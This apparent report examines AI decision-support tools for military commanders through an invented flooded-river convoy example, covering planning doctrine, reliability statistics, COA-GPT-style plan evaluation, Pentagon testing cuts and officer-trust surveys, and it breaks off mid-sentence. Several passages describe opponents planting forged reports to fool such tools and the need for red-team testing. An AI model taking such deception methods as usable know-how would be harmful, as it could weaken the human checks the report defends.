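# AI decision-support tools for military commanders: trust, reliability, and measuring decision time and uncertainty

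## What a command decision-support tool does, and what it leaves to the commander

A command decision-support tool is software that gives analyses, predictions or recommendations to a military commander, who then makes the decision. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A decision-support tool may sort incoming reports, estimate when a flooded road will reopen, or propose a complete plan. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) points out that armed forces have used computerised decision aids for decades, for instance in air defence.

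Most older tools follow rules that programmers wrote in advance. For example, a tool that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed applies the same formula every time, and anyone can check the calculation. Newer tools increasingly use machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from large numbers of examples. According to *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), Arthur Holland Michel's report for the International Committee of the Red Cross, learned rules may work better on problems too complex for a written formula, but users find it harder to see why the software produced a given output or to predict what it will produce next.

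The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University reports in *Beyond Targeting* (2026) that the US military has already adopted AI decision-support tools at combatant command headquarters around the world. The commander remains answerable for the decision, but it is harder to tell how much of it the commander still makes. That depends on what happens in a headquarters between receiving a task and issuing an order.

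### How a headquarters reaches a decision

In an invented example, a headquarters is told at 18:00 to get a convoy of medical supplies to a town across a river. Floods have closed all three crossings (north, middle and south). A civilian engineering team has enough equipment to reopen one of them by morning. It will choose which one during the night, and the headquarters has only patchy contact with it. Exactly one crossing will therefore be open tomorrow, but nobody yet knows which. The convoy leaves at 06:00, and the roads to the three crossings split so early that it would lose the whole day by taking the wrong one.

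NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) sets out the steps a staff would follow here. NATO wrote it for campaigns and major operations, but the sequence also applies to smaller tasks. The US Army teaches a similar process, the seven-step Military Decision-Making Process, which runs from receipt of the mission to the production of orders. A full run takes days or weeks, according to *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (2022), a paper by researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and other institutions. The convoy staff has only an evening. When levels of command plan in sequence, NATO's guideline is that each headquarters should use at most a third of the available time to reach its decision, so that subordinates can make their own plans. With twelve hours left, the commander should decide by 22:00,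 quite possibly before the engineers have made their own decision.

Early on, the commander writes down an intent, a short statement of what the force must achieve and which risks are acceptable. Here the intent might be to get the supplies to the town by tomorrow evening, but to deliver late rather than expose the drivers to serious danger. Meanwhile, the staff analyses the mission. NATO's planners start with a fact, work out its significance, and then identify what they should do about it. For example, the river is falling fastest at the middle crossing (fact), so the engineers could start work there soonest (significance), so the staff should get a drone over the middle road before dark (action). Where the staff lacks facts, it makes assumptions, such as that the engineers will finish on time. NATO allows an assumption only if it is logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue.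 If the assumption turns out to be false, the staff needs an alternative plan.

Next the staff drafts courses of action, which are worked-out options for carrying out the mission, each with its own forces, timing and risks. The obvious ones here send the convoy to the north, middle or south crossing, each with its own route and escort. Before the commander sees a draft in a decision briefing, it must be feasible with the time and resources available, worth its likely losses, complete, and suited to the mission. It must also differ enough from the other drafts to give the commander a real choice.

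The staff then wargames the surviving options move by move. The convoy acts, an opponent responds or the weather changes, and the convoy adapts. NATO treats the results as pointers to risk and opportunity, and cautions that they neither validate nor invalidate a course of action. The commander sets the criteria for comparing the options, and the staff applies them to every option with the same weights.

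At the briefing the staff recommends one course of action. The commander can accept it, accept it with changes, merge two or more options, or tell the staff to develop a new one. NATO expects the commander to draw on personal judgement and experience as well as the recommendation, and to explain the choice, including the risks accepted. The staff then turns the decision into a plan and orders. The commander has already shaped the outcome before signing, by stating the intent, approving the list of critical information, reviewing the early drafts and setting the criteria.

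### What goes in and what comes out

Software can take on work at every one of these steps. The table follows the convoy through them, with invented figures.

| Step | What goes in | What a tool can put out | In the convoy case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Messages, images, sensor readings | A sorted and filtered set of reports | 400 road reports, with those about the crossings on top |
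| Mission analysis | The sorted reports, maps | A description of the situation | Water levels and road conditions on one map |
| Mission analysis | Current readings, records of past cases | A prediction | Middle open 50%, north 40%, south 10% |
| Drafting | The goal, the limits, the available vehicles | Candidate courses of action | A route, a timetable and a fuel estimate for each crossing |
| Comparison | The candidates, criteria and weights | A ranking | Middle first, north second, south third |
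| Decision briefing | The ranking and a rule for choosing | A recommendation | Send the convoy to the middle crossing |
| Orders | The approved course of action, a standard format | Draft orders | A movement order for the transport company |

Parts of such a tool already exist. The Army Research Laboratory paper describes an experimental program, Simple Yeho, that suggests routes across terrain using layers for elevation, obstacles and roads. It also describes an Automated Planning Framework that compares a mission's actual progress with the plan. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, has published an account of JPS, a planning suite that staffs use to create and edit orders and phasing diagrams.

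What a commander has to take on trust depends on the type of output. In its observations on Holland Michel's report, the ICRC separates descriptive outputs ("this vehicle is an armoured fighting vehicle") from predictive ones, which forecast events, and prescriptive ones, which propose what to do. A description of the river can be wrong about the river, and a prediction can also be wrong about how engineers choose. A recommendation also includes a judgement about what matters.

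Suppose the road to the middle crossing runs past a minefield and the road north does not. The table ranks the crossings by probability alone, so it still puts the middle one first. A commander with the intent above might give up ten percentage points for the safer road. How many points safety is worth is a judgment that data can't settle. Either the commander sets that weight or someone set it earlier, perhaps a programmer who knew nothing about this convoy. Holland Michel argues more generally that tools for more complex tasks embed more assumptions, and that machine learning makes those assumptions harder to show to the user and to check.

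### Why commanders want them

The clearest reason to use a decision-support tool is the volume of information. Three officers who split 400 road reports between 18:00 and 22:00 have under two minutes for each, even if they do nothing else. Holland Michel lists lapses in concentration, fatigue and stress among the human weaknesses that supporters hope software will offset. Researchers at the Army Research Laboratory judge that coordinating operations across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace is becoming humanly impossible. They also criticize the existing planning process for being slow and relying on rigid assumptions.

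These tools may also help commanders comply with the law of armed conflict, which requires them to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians and to weigh the information available to them. The ICRC, which is wary of the tools on other grounds, accepts that faster and broader analysis could help.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that advanced AI tools can cut processes that take hours or even days to seconds, while humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. CSET quotes him and adds that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, did targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Holland Michel cites a much older experiment, published in 2003, in which a planning aid cut one planning process from 16 hours to 20 minutes. These savings in people and hours look large, but a headquarters could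 achieve them and still make a bad decision, such as sending its convoy to a closed crossing.

CSET's own proposals are closer to the convoy than to targeting. One of its two case studies covers the resupply of ammunition to artillery and rocket units, and the other covers the 72-hour cycle in which planners prepare each day's air sorties. CSET expects AI tools to make both faster and more flexible with fewer staff, but acknowledges that they would bring new risks. It found that the main obstacle is data, much of which individual units keep in slides or home-made spreadsheets. This affects the quality of the tools' output as well as their adoption. If the load limits of the temporary bridges exist only in an engineer officer's spreadsheet, a tool will rank the crossings without them, and the ranking will look as complete as one that included them.

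### The doubts

Even researchers at the Army Research Laboratory, who want more AI in planning, wrote in 2022 that its best-known successes had come in games such as chess and Go, where both players see the whole board. Commanders in war have incomplete, uncertain and sometimes deliberately false information. The researchers' assessment of AI's ability deserves little weight now because the software of 2022 is long out of date. But part of the difficulty lies outside the software. If engineers have not yet chosen a crossing, for example, a better model cannot detect their choice.

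The ICRC worries about tempo because time pressure can keep people from considering information from different sources. Armies themselves have recognised slowing down, or "tactical patience", as a way to reduce civilian casualties. The ICRC therefore wants commanders to keep enough time to deliberate, even where a tool would let them go faster. This conflicts with the case for speed less than it seems to, because a tool that sorts the road reports by 18:30 gives the commander more time to think before 22:00. The commander loses that time if the headquarters uses the saved hours as a reason to make the deadline earlier.

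Nadibaidze and colleagues question the word "support". They note that calling software "support", "aid" or "assistance" implies that it strengthens the human role, when in many cases its use seems to weaken it. They keep the term because everyone uses it, but they don't assume that the software actually supports people. That seems right, but it leaves open the practical question of how an observer in the headquarters would tell whether the tool is supporting the commander or has taken the commander's place.

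### Augmenting or superseding

A tool augments the commander's judgement if, in actual use, the commander can form a view without it, see what its advice is based on, get other options, and reject the advice in the time available. To the extent that the commander cannot do these things, the tool replaces that judgement, regardless of who signs the order. An observer can check for each of these four abilities.

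An observer can check each of these. The observer can test whether the commander is able to form an independent view by asking for a provisional choice and a reason before anyone opens the recommendation, or by running an exercise with the tool switched off. The observer can test whether the basis of the advice is visible by asking the commander which readings put the middle crossing first and what change would put the north crossing there instead. "The system gives it 50%" does not answer that question. The observer can also request an option that the tool did not list, such as the middle road with a mine-clearing vehicle in front, and see whether the staff can still develop it.

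The time available for a decision has to be measured. Suppose the recommendation appears at 21:50, the decision is due at 22:00, and checking the river readings takes half an hour. The commander can reject the recommendation but has no checked alternative to replace it. If the same software had made the same recommendation at 20:00, the choice would still have been open. Whether the commander has a real choice therefore depends on the tool, the staff and the deadline together, not just the software.

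Much of this turns what the ICRC asks of designers and armed forces into observable checks. The ICRC wants users to be able to understand and challenge outputs, check them against another source, and disregard them where appropriate, and to have time to do all of this.

A formal right of approval guarantees none of this. Holland Michel describes how one complex tool can combine analyses that people used to carry out separately, until the human's only role is to approve or refuse a finished plan. The commander then decides whether to believe the software rather than which crossing to use, and automation bias, the habit of following a tool's advice more than its accuracy warrants, makes approval more likely. This leaves the commander with less choice than NATO's four replies, because a commander cannot merge two options after seeing only one, or sensibly amend a plan whose parts are hidden.

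Problems can also start long before the briefing. The US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned warns that early mistakes by a staff unfamiliar with the planning steps grow more damaging as planning goes on. The warning is about human staffs, but it applies equally to an automatic filter. If the software files a farmer's message about a collapsed culvert on the north road under "agriculture" at 18:20, even a carefully prepared briefing at 22:00 will leave it out.

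Commanders have always depended on staffs who filter, summarise and recommend, and even before software they often approved recommendations with little scrutiny. The U.S. Army's *Military Decision-Making Process*, a handbook for staffs, aims to reverse poor planning habits seen in exercises and reminds readers that the process is more than a "check the box staff exercise". A rushed staff recommendation could fail all four checks. But a human staff has people at separate steps whom the commander can question and who may object unasked. A tool that merges the steps removes these chances to question and object unless its designers and the headquarters restore them.

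### Trust and the words around it

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean at least two things. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a tool, whether or not that reliance is justified. Trustworthiness is the set of properties of the tool that justify relying on it. A commander may trust a poor tool because its maps look professional, or distrust a good one because it picked the wrong crossing last week.

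Reliability, one of the properties that make a tool trustworthy, is how often the tool performs a stated task correctly under stated conditions. If a tool identified the right river crossing on 45 of 50 nights when the river flooded, its reliability at that task on those nights was 90%. This figure does not show how well the tool would choose a crossing when the river is frozen, or how well it would draft orders.

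A tool that states probabilities is well calibrated if those probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the crossings it gives an 80% chance of being open, for example, about 80% turn out to be open. Good calibration alone does not make a tool useful. Since exactly one of the three crossings opens each night, software that always gave each a one-in-three chance would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the commander choose among them.

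Appropriate reliance means that the person using the tool follows its advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. One night is not enough to tell whether an officer does this, because an officer who accepts all the advice also appears to use good judgement whenever the tool is right. Appropriate reliance is also hard to practise, because at 22:00 the commander does not know whether the advice is right. The commander has to judge from the tool's record on similar nights and from any evidence that has reached the headquarters by another route.

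## What shows that a tool is reliable enough to use

Until a tool has a record in service, a headquarters can judge it only by its test results. The tester first has to define the task and conditions precisely enough that the tool could fail. "Predicts river crossings well" is too vague. A testable task would be to name at 22:00, from the gauge readings and road reports available by then, the crossing that will be open at 06:00, when the river is in flood and a civilian team is choosing where to work. Someone can check the answer the next morning. The tester also has to decide beforehand how to score borderline cases, such as a crossing that opens at 06:40, so that the decision isn't left to people who want the tool to pass.

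The origin of the training data also matters, because a tool can only learn from recorded cases. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the US Army War College, lists data provenance among the grounds for trusting tools that describe current conditions, along with model validation, robustness, calibration and expert oversight. For example, if army engineers did the repairs in every flood in the training records, the tool would learn where soldiers start, perhaps wherever heavy trucks can get close. A civilian team might start with the crossing nearest the hospital, and the tool would not learn that from more records of army repairs.

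Records can also be false. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, notes that American units in Vietnam exaggerated enemy casualties to please their superiors. A model trained on those reports would have learned to predict the exaggerated counts, so its predictions would have matched later reports very well while overstating actual casualties.

### How much a clean test proves

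A test has to use cases that were not in the tool's training data. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, illustrates why with three products that weigh 100, 150 and 200 grams and cost $1.00, $1.50 and $2.00. Dividing the weight by 100 gives the right price for all three. A wavier curve can pass through the same three points but give a price of $1.68 for a 120-gram product instead of $1.20. Both rules fit the known products perfectly, so only a new product can distinguish between them. The wavy curve is an example of overfitting, a close match to the training cases that does not carry over to others. Once developers have looked at the failures in a test and adjusted the software, the test cases have become training cases and can no longer test the tool.

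Suppose the tool now gets n unseen cases right in a row. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of that clean run is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a tool completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A tool that fails more often than this would complete all n trials without a failure less than one time in twenty.

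| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Shortcut, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15.0% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

A tool that fails one time in four could still get through ten trials without a failure. Showing with 95% confidence that a tool is at least 95% reliable takes 59 trials without a failure. Showing 99% reliability takes 299, and showing 99.9% takes 2,995. If the tool fails once, showing 95% reliability takes 93 trials. At the same confidence level, a tool that was right on 45 of 50 flood nights could have a true reliability as low as about 80%.

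All of this assumes independent trials, which are hard to get. Fifty nights from one long flood involve the same engineers and the same broken road, so they may provide only as much evidence as a few independent trials. A report of "500 successful tests" is therefore hard to judge without knowing how many different floods, rivers and teams the tests covered.

### Missing, deceptive and rare data

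The arithmetic also holds only if the test cases resemble those in use, and an opponent has a strong incentive to make them differ. Testers can run the tool several times on a night whose outcome they know: once with all the data, once without the gauge at the middle crossing, once with an old reading under a new timestamp, and once with a forged message that the north road has collapsed. If the prediction for the middle crossing stays at 50% when its gauge is missing, the staff needs to know whether the gauge never affected the prediction or the software filled the gap with a guess.

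Forgery is the harder case because 3/n applies only to failures that happen by chance, and an opponent who finds a message that fools the tool can send it every night. Testers therefore need people who try to break the tool on purpose. This testing produces a list of the attacks people tried and what each one did, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

Rare conditions cause trouble even for a detector that works as advertised. Suppose an opponent plants false road reports, and a tool flags 95% of the planted ones while wrongly flagging 5% of the genuine ones. In an exercise with 200 planted and 200 genuine reports, it raises 190 correct flags and 10 false ones, so 95% of its flags are right. In the field only one report in a hundred is false. Over ten nights the headquarters receives 4,000 reports, 40 of them planted. The tool catches 38 of those and also flags 198 of the 3,960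 genuine reports. Of its 236 flags, 38 are right, which is 16%. The same figure follows from the rates alone:

(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16.

The detector works as well in the field as it did in the exercise, but planted reports are much rarer there, so false alarms from its 5% error rate on genuine reports far outnumber the planted reports it catches. Overall accuracy does not show this, because the tool classifies 95% of reports correctly in both settings. Software that never flagged anything would classify about 99% of field reports correctly.

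### Trials with staffs, and the cost of each error

Three tired officers now receive about 24 flags a night, and testing the software alone cannot show how they will respond. They may run out of time checking every flag, or they may stop checking. A trial with real staffs has comparable teams work through the same past nights, some teams with the tool and some without, and scores their final choice of crossing as well as the software's output. Suppose the tool alone is right on 36 of 40 nights, staffs alone on 28, and staffs with the tool on 31. The software passes, but staffs using it are right on only three more nights than staffs without it, although the software alone is right on eight more. The US Air Force's DASH experiments are trials of this general kind.

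Such trials are expensive, and the small-sample problem is worse in them because forty decisions by one staff are not forty independent cases. Starting early helps. In December 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, recommended that Pentagon policy require testers to contribute to acquisition strategies, testing to proceed in repeated rounds, and users to give feedback throughout. GAO reported that the Pentagon agreed with seven of its 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five, and rejected one, which was addressed to the Navy and concerned agreements with end users.

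Whether a tool is reliable enough depends on how much harm each kind of error does, as well as on its test results. Let F be the loss from acting on a false warning and M the loss from ignoring a true one. Acting on a warning reduces the average loss when the chance that the warning is right exceeds F/(F + M). A staff officer can check a flagged report in five minutes, and believing a planted one could delay the convoy by a day, or 1,440 minutes. The threshold is then 5/1,445, or about 0.3%, so flags that are right 16% of the time easily justify a check. If the headquarters instead closed a road whenever the tool flagged a report about it, and each needless closure caused a half-day delay, the threshold would rise to 720/2,160, or one third, and the same flags would be far too unreliable to justify the closure.

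The commander should decide what rate of missed planted reports is tolerable before the test, since that determines how large the test has to be. If the headquarters can tolerate missing one planted report in a hundred, the tool must catch 299 planted reports without a miss. Ordinary traffic of 400 reports a night would take about 75 nights to supply that many, and somebody would still have to establish which ones were false. Testers will therefore have to write most of the forgeries themselves, and the result will depend partly on how well they predict what the opponent would plant.

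### Why plans are harder to test

A tester who knows which reports an opponent planted can mark each of the tool's flags right or wrong. Testers can seldom score plans this way, because a headquarters carries out only one of them. They can check in the morning which crossing is open, but if a convoy takes another road, they can't learn whether it would have broken down or been ambushed on the north road.

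Because of luck, a plan's result is also a poor measure of its quality. Suppose the middle crossing has a 50% chance of working, the north 40% and the south 10%, and all three roads are equally safe. The middle crossing is the right choice, but it will fail on about half the nights, while the south crossing is a bad choice that will work on one night in ten. One failure is therefore almost no evidence about the tool. It takes around fifty nights to distinguish a tool that is right half the time from a blind pick, which is right a third of the time. Pfaff similarly argues that a failed plan may still have been the best one available, and that a successful one may have rested on spurious correlations.

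Testers can check parts of a plan, such as travel times, fuel estimates and bridge loads, against correct answers. To test the whole plan, they usually rely on simulation, where they can run the same situation many times and use a score as a proxy for success.

### What COA-GPT's score shows

The best-known experiment of this type is *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), from the US Army Research Laboratory. The researchers gave a commercial language model a description of a mission, the positions of all forces on both sides, and excerpts from military doctrine. The model then wrote complete courses of action, with one command for every friendly unit. It produced a first draft in seconds and, with comments from a person, a final version in a few minutes.

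The researchers tested the plans in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. A friendly force had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit lost and each retreat back over a bridge. The researchers generated five plans with each version of the system and ran each plan ten times. They compared the results with those of earlier programs that had learned the scenario through trial and error, one of them over 112,000 simulated battles, and of a human expert who played it 15 times.

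The language model beat the earlier programs on average when it worked from text alone and without human comments. Its scores rose after two rounds of comments, and the best version scored 3.4% below the expert. It also lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because it issued one set of orders at the start, while the expert and the older programs could react throughout.

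These results show that the model could turn a written mission into orders that a simulator could carry out, and that the orders worked well against this enemy under this scoring rule. That was a real finding in early 2024, but the results give much weaker support to the paper's claim of superiority in producing strategically sound plans. The enemy held fixed positions and followed fixed patrols. The game is mostly deterministic, so ten runs of one plan add little to a single run, and each fifty-run average covers only five different plans. Some of the improvement also came from whoever wrote the comments, which were the same two standard instructions for every plan and contained substantial tactical advice, such as splitting the force to attack both enemy artillery units.

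The scoring rule is a separate problem. A plan that loses ten units and destroys ten gets the same net score for combat, zero, as a plan in which nobody fires a shot. Few commanders would regard those outcomes as equal. Gallitelli compares the count of enemy losses with the body counts of the Vietnam War, which rewarded attrition and did not measure the opponent's will to continue. He adds that the score leaves out civilians and long-term consequences, and that the system had the exact location of every unit. A tool tuned to such a score could produce plans that work very well in the game but fail outside it. Because he objects to what the score leaves out, his criticism would apply just as much to a newer language model.

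Goecks and Waytowich named a more realistic opponent as future work, and others have since built one. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides planning among several language-model agents, then tests the resulting plan against a simulated opponent that predicts where important units will go and moves to stop them. This opponent suppressed the plans 31.8% more than a conventional rule-based one did. The planning method raised mission success by 19.4% and cut operational cost by 41.7% compared with a single request to a language model. The harder opponent is a clear improvement because it exposes weaknesses that a scripted one would miss. But it is still simulated, and a stricter test does not necessarily predict real operations better. To show that it does, someone would have to compare simulated results with exercises or past operations.

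*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) is another example of work on generating plans. *WARBENCH* (2026), a set of test problems for language models in military decisions, notes that evaluation still relies mostly on measures of tactical success and argues for also testing whether models stay within legal and ethical limits. A convoy plan that went through a protected hospital compound to reach the open crossing would still get a perfect score for arrival time.

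### Reliability or fit

Pfaff argues that, for predictions and recommendations, commanders should stop asking whether the software is reliable in isolation. He borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as whether a vehicle is a tank, has a right answer that more data and computing power can help to find, so validation scores and past accuracy are suitable measures. A mystery has no objectively correct solution, and Pfaff counts enemy intent and future courses of action among the mysteries. For these, he would judge how well the people, software, data and procedures together fit the environment they work in.

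Pfaff divides fit into three parts. Representational fit is whether the arrangement picks up the relevant information and presents it accurately and clearly, without overloading anyone. Inferential fit is whether people and software together reach plausible explanations that suit the context. Adaptive fit is whether those explanations lead to timely decisions, and whether feedback improves the next round. Staffs would assess all three in every decision cycle and watch for drift. Pfaff notes that fit doesn't have to be perfect, just as a predator only has to catch enough prey to survive.

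He also cites an argument by John Zerilli and co-authors that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop monitoring a tool that rarely fails. This is a good reason to test the staff and the software together, but not to prefer worse software, since the convoy suffers the consequences of every error the staff misses.

Pfaff gives no scale or pass mark for fit, but an exercise might provide ways to measure it. For representational fit, the exercise director could hide 20 decisive facts, such as a collapsed culvert, among the road reports and count how many reach the 22:00 briefing. For inferential fit, the staff could write down what it expects to see next if its explanation is right, and someone could count how often those predictions come true. For adaptive fit, the director could announce halfway through that the engineers have lost their equipment and time how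 long the staff keeps planning as if they still had it.

Each of these measures is workable, and each is also a reliability figure for a stated task under stated conditions. The test now covers a headquarters rather than a piece of software. The same small-sample arithmetic applies, and each trial takes more resources because it occupies a staff. On this reading, Pfaff makes a good case for testing something larger than the software, but a weaker one for abandoning reliability.

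The line between puzzles and mysteries is also less firm than Pfaff's argument requires. At 22:00 nobody can know which crossing the engineers will choose, but by 06:00 the answer is known, and over many nights a tester can check a tool's probabilities against those answers. Much of what staffs ask about an enemy can be checked the same way, such as whether a brigade will cross the river by noon. Some questions are never settled, such as what an enemy commander intended or whether a rejected plan would have worked better. Pfaff's approach has the most to offer on these questions, but they are also the ones where fit is hardest to measure. The officers judging plausibility would be the same ones who had spent the evening reading the tool's explanations, so they could accept a mistake because it was fluently explained.

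### What engineers, operators and lawyers mean by trustworthy

People who agree that a tool must be trustworthy may still want different evidence. *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* (Plummer, 2025) describes three groups in the US defence department who each mean something different by "trustworthy". Plummer, a former Army officer and Pentagon official, now works at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The last column applies his scheme to the convoy.

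| Group | What "trustworthy" means to them | Evidence they would want | What could still go wrong with the convoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Secure against tampering, technically verified | Laboratory tests, independent verification | The tool stalls on the headquarters' patchy connection |
| Operators | Dependable and easy enough to use under pressure | Field trials, actual adoption | The staff likes a tool that often picks the wrong crossing |
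| Lawyers and compliance officers | Explainable, with a human in the loop | Explanations, procedures for human control | The commander approves advice that nobody had time to check |

Plummer wants the operators' definition to come first. He expects the engineers' definition to produce tools that are secure but brittle, and the lawyers' definition to ensure mainly that there is someone to blame. He thinks Pentagon programmes drift toward whatever is easiest to measure and defend in a review. He proposes formally assessing operators' trust before an AI system enters production, and giving a single official the power to settle conflicts between the definitions.

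Plummer makes a strong case for testing with the people who will use the tool. But his headline measure, adoption, reflects trust, which can be misplaced. His practical questions are better: whether the tool works with disrupted communications, whether it reduces mental effort, whether a command post can connect it to other systems without an engineer, and whether it fails gracefully. A tester could answer all four, but a full test would also have to measure how often the advice is right.

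The three definitions conflict less than they appear to in the table, because the same failure can matter under all of them. If a forged message fools the software, the engineer has a finding, the operator may lose a convoy, and the lawyer has an incident to investigate. But gathering evidence for each definition draws on the same money and test time, so somebody has to decide which evidence a programme may go without.

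### The state of operational testing at the Pentagon

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, is responsible for independently checking whether new US military systems work in realistic use. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff and drop any functions that duplicated others or that the law did not require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit published on 30 June, found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing.

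GAO's lists of civilian posts by area add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, who want the cuts reversed, cite GAO for a higher starting figure of 126 authorised civilian posts. They put the budget cut at almost 80% in a letter released in August by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, but staff cuts do not account for all of that fall. GAO's explanations include completed tests, cancelled programmes, mergers and the oversight office's judgement that some programmes no longer needed oversight, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

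The remaining officers told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in unfamiliar areas, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving systems with undocumented faults. The office also had trouble accessing its test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. Military Times notes that GAO identified no confirmed case of a faulty system reaching troops undetected.

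Two details matter especially for software. The reorganisation abolished the directorate that dealt with strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, although the office also set up new units for cyber and space. As of February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the "middle tier" route, a faster way of buying and fielding new equipment. A decision-support tool that took this route would probably reach a headquarters without the office's scrutiny, and the unit using it would have to do more of the testing itself.

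Hegseth's stated reasons were efficiency and speed. His order projected savings of more than $300 million a year, and in November 2025 he said the Pentagon meant to accept more risk in acquisition to reduce risk in operations. That trade can make sense if early users find faults quickly and can report them, but it makes less sense for a tool whose errors, such as choosing the wrong crossing, look like ordinary bad luck.

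Congress has since required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. As of May 2026, the Pentagon had not delivered a report Congress had ordered on the effects of the cuts, and in June the office was still analysing its workload. According to the August letter, the Pentagon had not carried out any of GAO's 13 recommendations on test policy.

Outsiders can also see fewer of the test results. The office used to publish unclassified annual reports on major programmes, but by 31 July 2026 it had removed all of them from its website, according to the letter. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported the removal at the end of August. The Pentagon's explanation was that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details into a map of weaknesses, according to Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار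 الأسلحة*, which relays an account by the American outlet Responsible Statecraft. A defence official said that authorised users could still read the reports on a secure internal network. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026) has put its own copies online.

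## Why trust depends on sustained performance

Testing gives a commander a first expectation of how well a tool will perform, and experience then changes it. Before the 22:00 briefing in the convoy's headquarters, the commander expects the tool to be right on perhaps eight nights in ten. The commander then follows its recommendation or overrules it. By 06:00 somebody knows which crossing is open, and the next evening the commander expects slightly more or slightly less of the tool. The commander can update this expectation every night, unless nobody checks the advice that the commander overruled, or the news about the crossing reaches the transport company but not the commander.

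In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, Balis and O'Neill (2022) describe trust as positive expectations of how the software will behave, without assuming it has motives. They add that trust requires risk, so a commander who would lose nothing from a wrong answer does not need to trust the software. They argue that trust depends on the user's competence and the institution as well as on good performance. In mature uses of AI, they expect people to trust the software's supplier as well as the software.

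Use is a poor sign of trust, because people may have no choice. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that one US official has told subordinates not to bring in any product they haven't run through AI at least once, in order to force them to learn. Those who obey will use AI whether or not they trust it.

### How trust falls and recovers

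In a classic study of industrial automation, *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems* (Lee and Moray, 1992), volunteers ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and chose between automatic and manual control. When a pump developed a fault, their trust fell, and it recovered gradually over later runs. They tended to take manual control when their confidence in themselves exceeded their trust in the automatic controls. By the same logic, a new staff that doubts its own judgement may follow a tool it hardly trusts.

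Experience with an AI tool can raise or lower trust in it. Operators in the US Air Force's DASH experiments reported growing trust, while earlier research found that high initial trust in AI erodes as users see it underperform. These findings are compatible. If a tool is right 80% of the time, an officer who expected 95% should come to trust it less, and one who expected 50% should trust it more.

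Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, tested which features of a military AI system raise or lower officers' trust. In October 2023 he surveyed senior officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges, using a conjoint experiment. Each officer read nine descriptions of a fictional war in which the US Army uses a new AI-enabled technology against a peer adversary. They rated their trust in the technology from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Nine features varied at random across descriptions, so he could estimate the effect of each feature separately.

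| Feature | Version described | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Moderate | 0.59 |
| Precision | Substantial | 0.62 |
| Precision | Maximum | 0.70 |
| Control | Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Control | Shared between human and machine | 0.68 |
| Contribution to the mission | High | 0.67 |
| Civilian deaths | Highest level | 0.47 |

Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust, which was 0.31 lower at the highest level of deaths than at the lowest. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with no regulation. Whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space made no clear difference, nor did which other countries had adopted it.

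Officers in this survey therefore considered accuracy, but also factors that a track record does not show. A headquarters could raise its officers' trust by announcing new oversight even if the tool kept making the same mistakes. The survey is less informative about the cycle itself. Officers were told how precise the technology was, whereas a commander in the field has to infer this from results. Lushenko acknowledges that he did not study how trust changes over time or reproduce the lack of sleep and anxiety of a real crisis. The survey also described technology used by forces in the field, so his conclusions about strategic deliberations rest on the assumption that officers judge both kinds of AI in much the same way. He suggests that anyone who doubts this repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios.

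One respondent wanted accuracy above 95% from strike systems for which no human could be held accountable. Showing even 95% accuracy with 95% confidence takes 59 straight successes, which few commanders will see.

### What forty good nights are worth

Bayesian updating is a rule for revising an expectation as results come in. It starts from a prior, a statement of how likely each possible success rate seemed beforehand. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If the tool then gets s cases right out of n, the rule weights each possible rate p by the chance that it would have produced that record, which is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s). The weighted average of all the rates is

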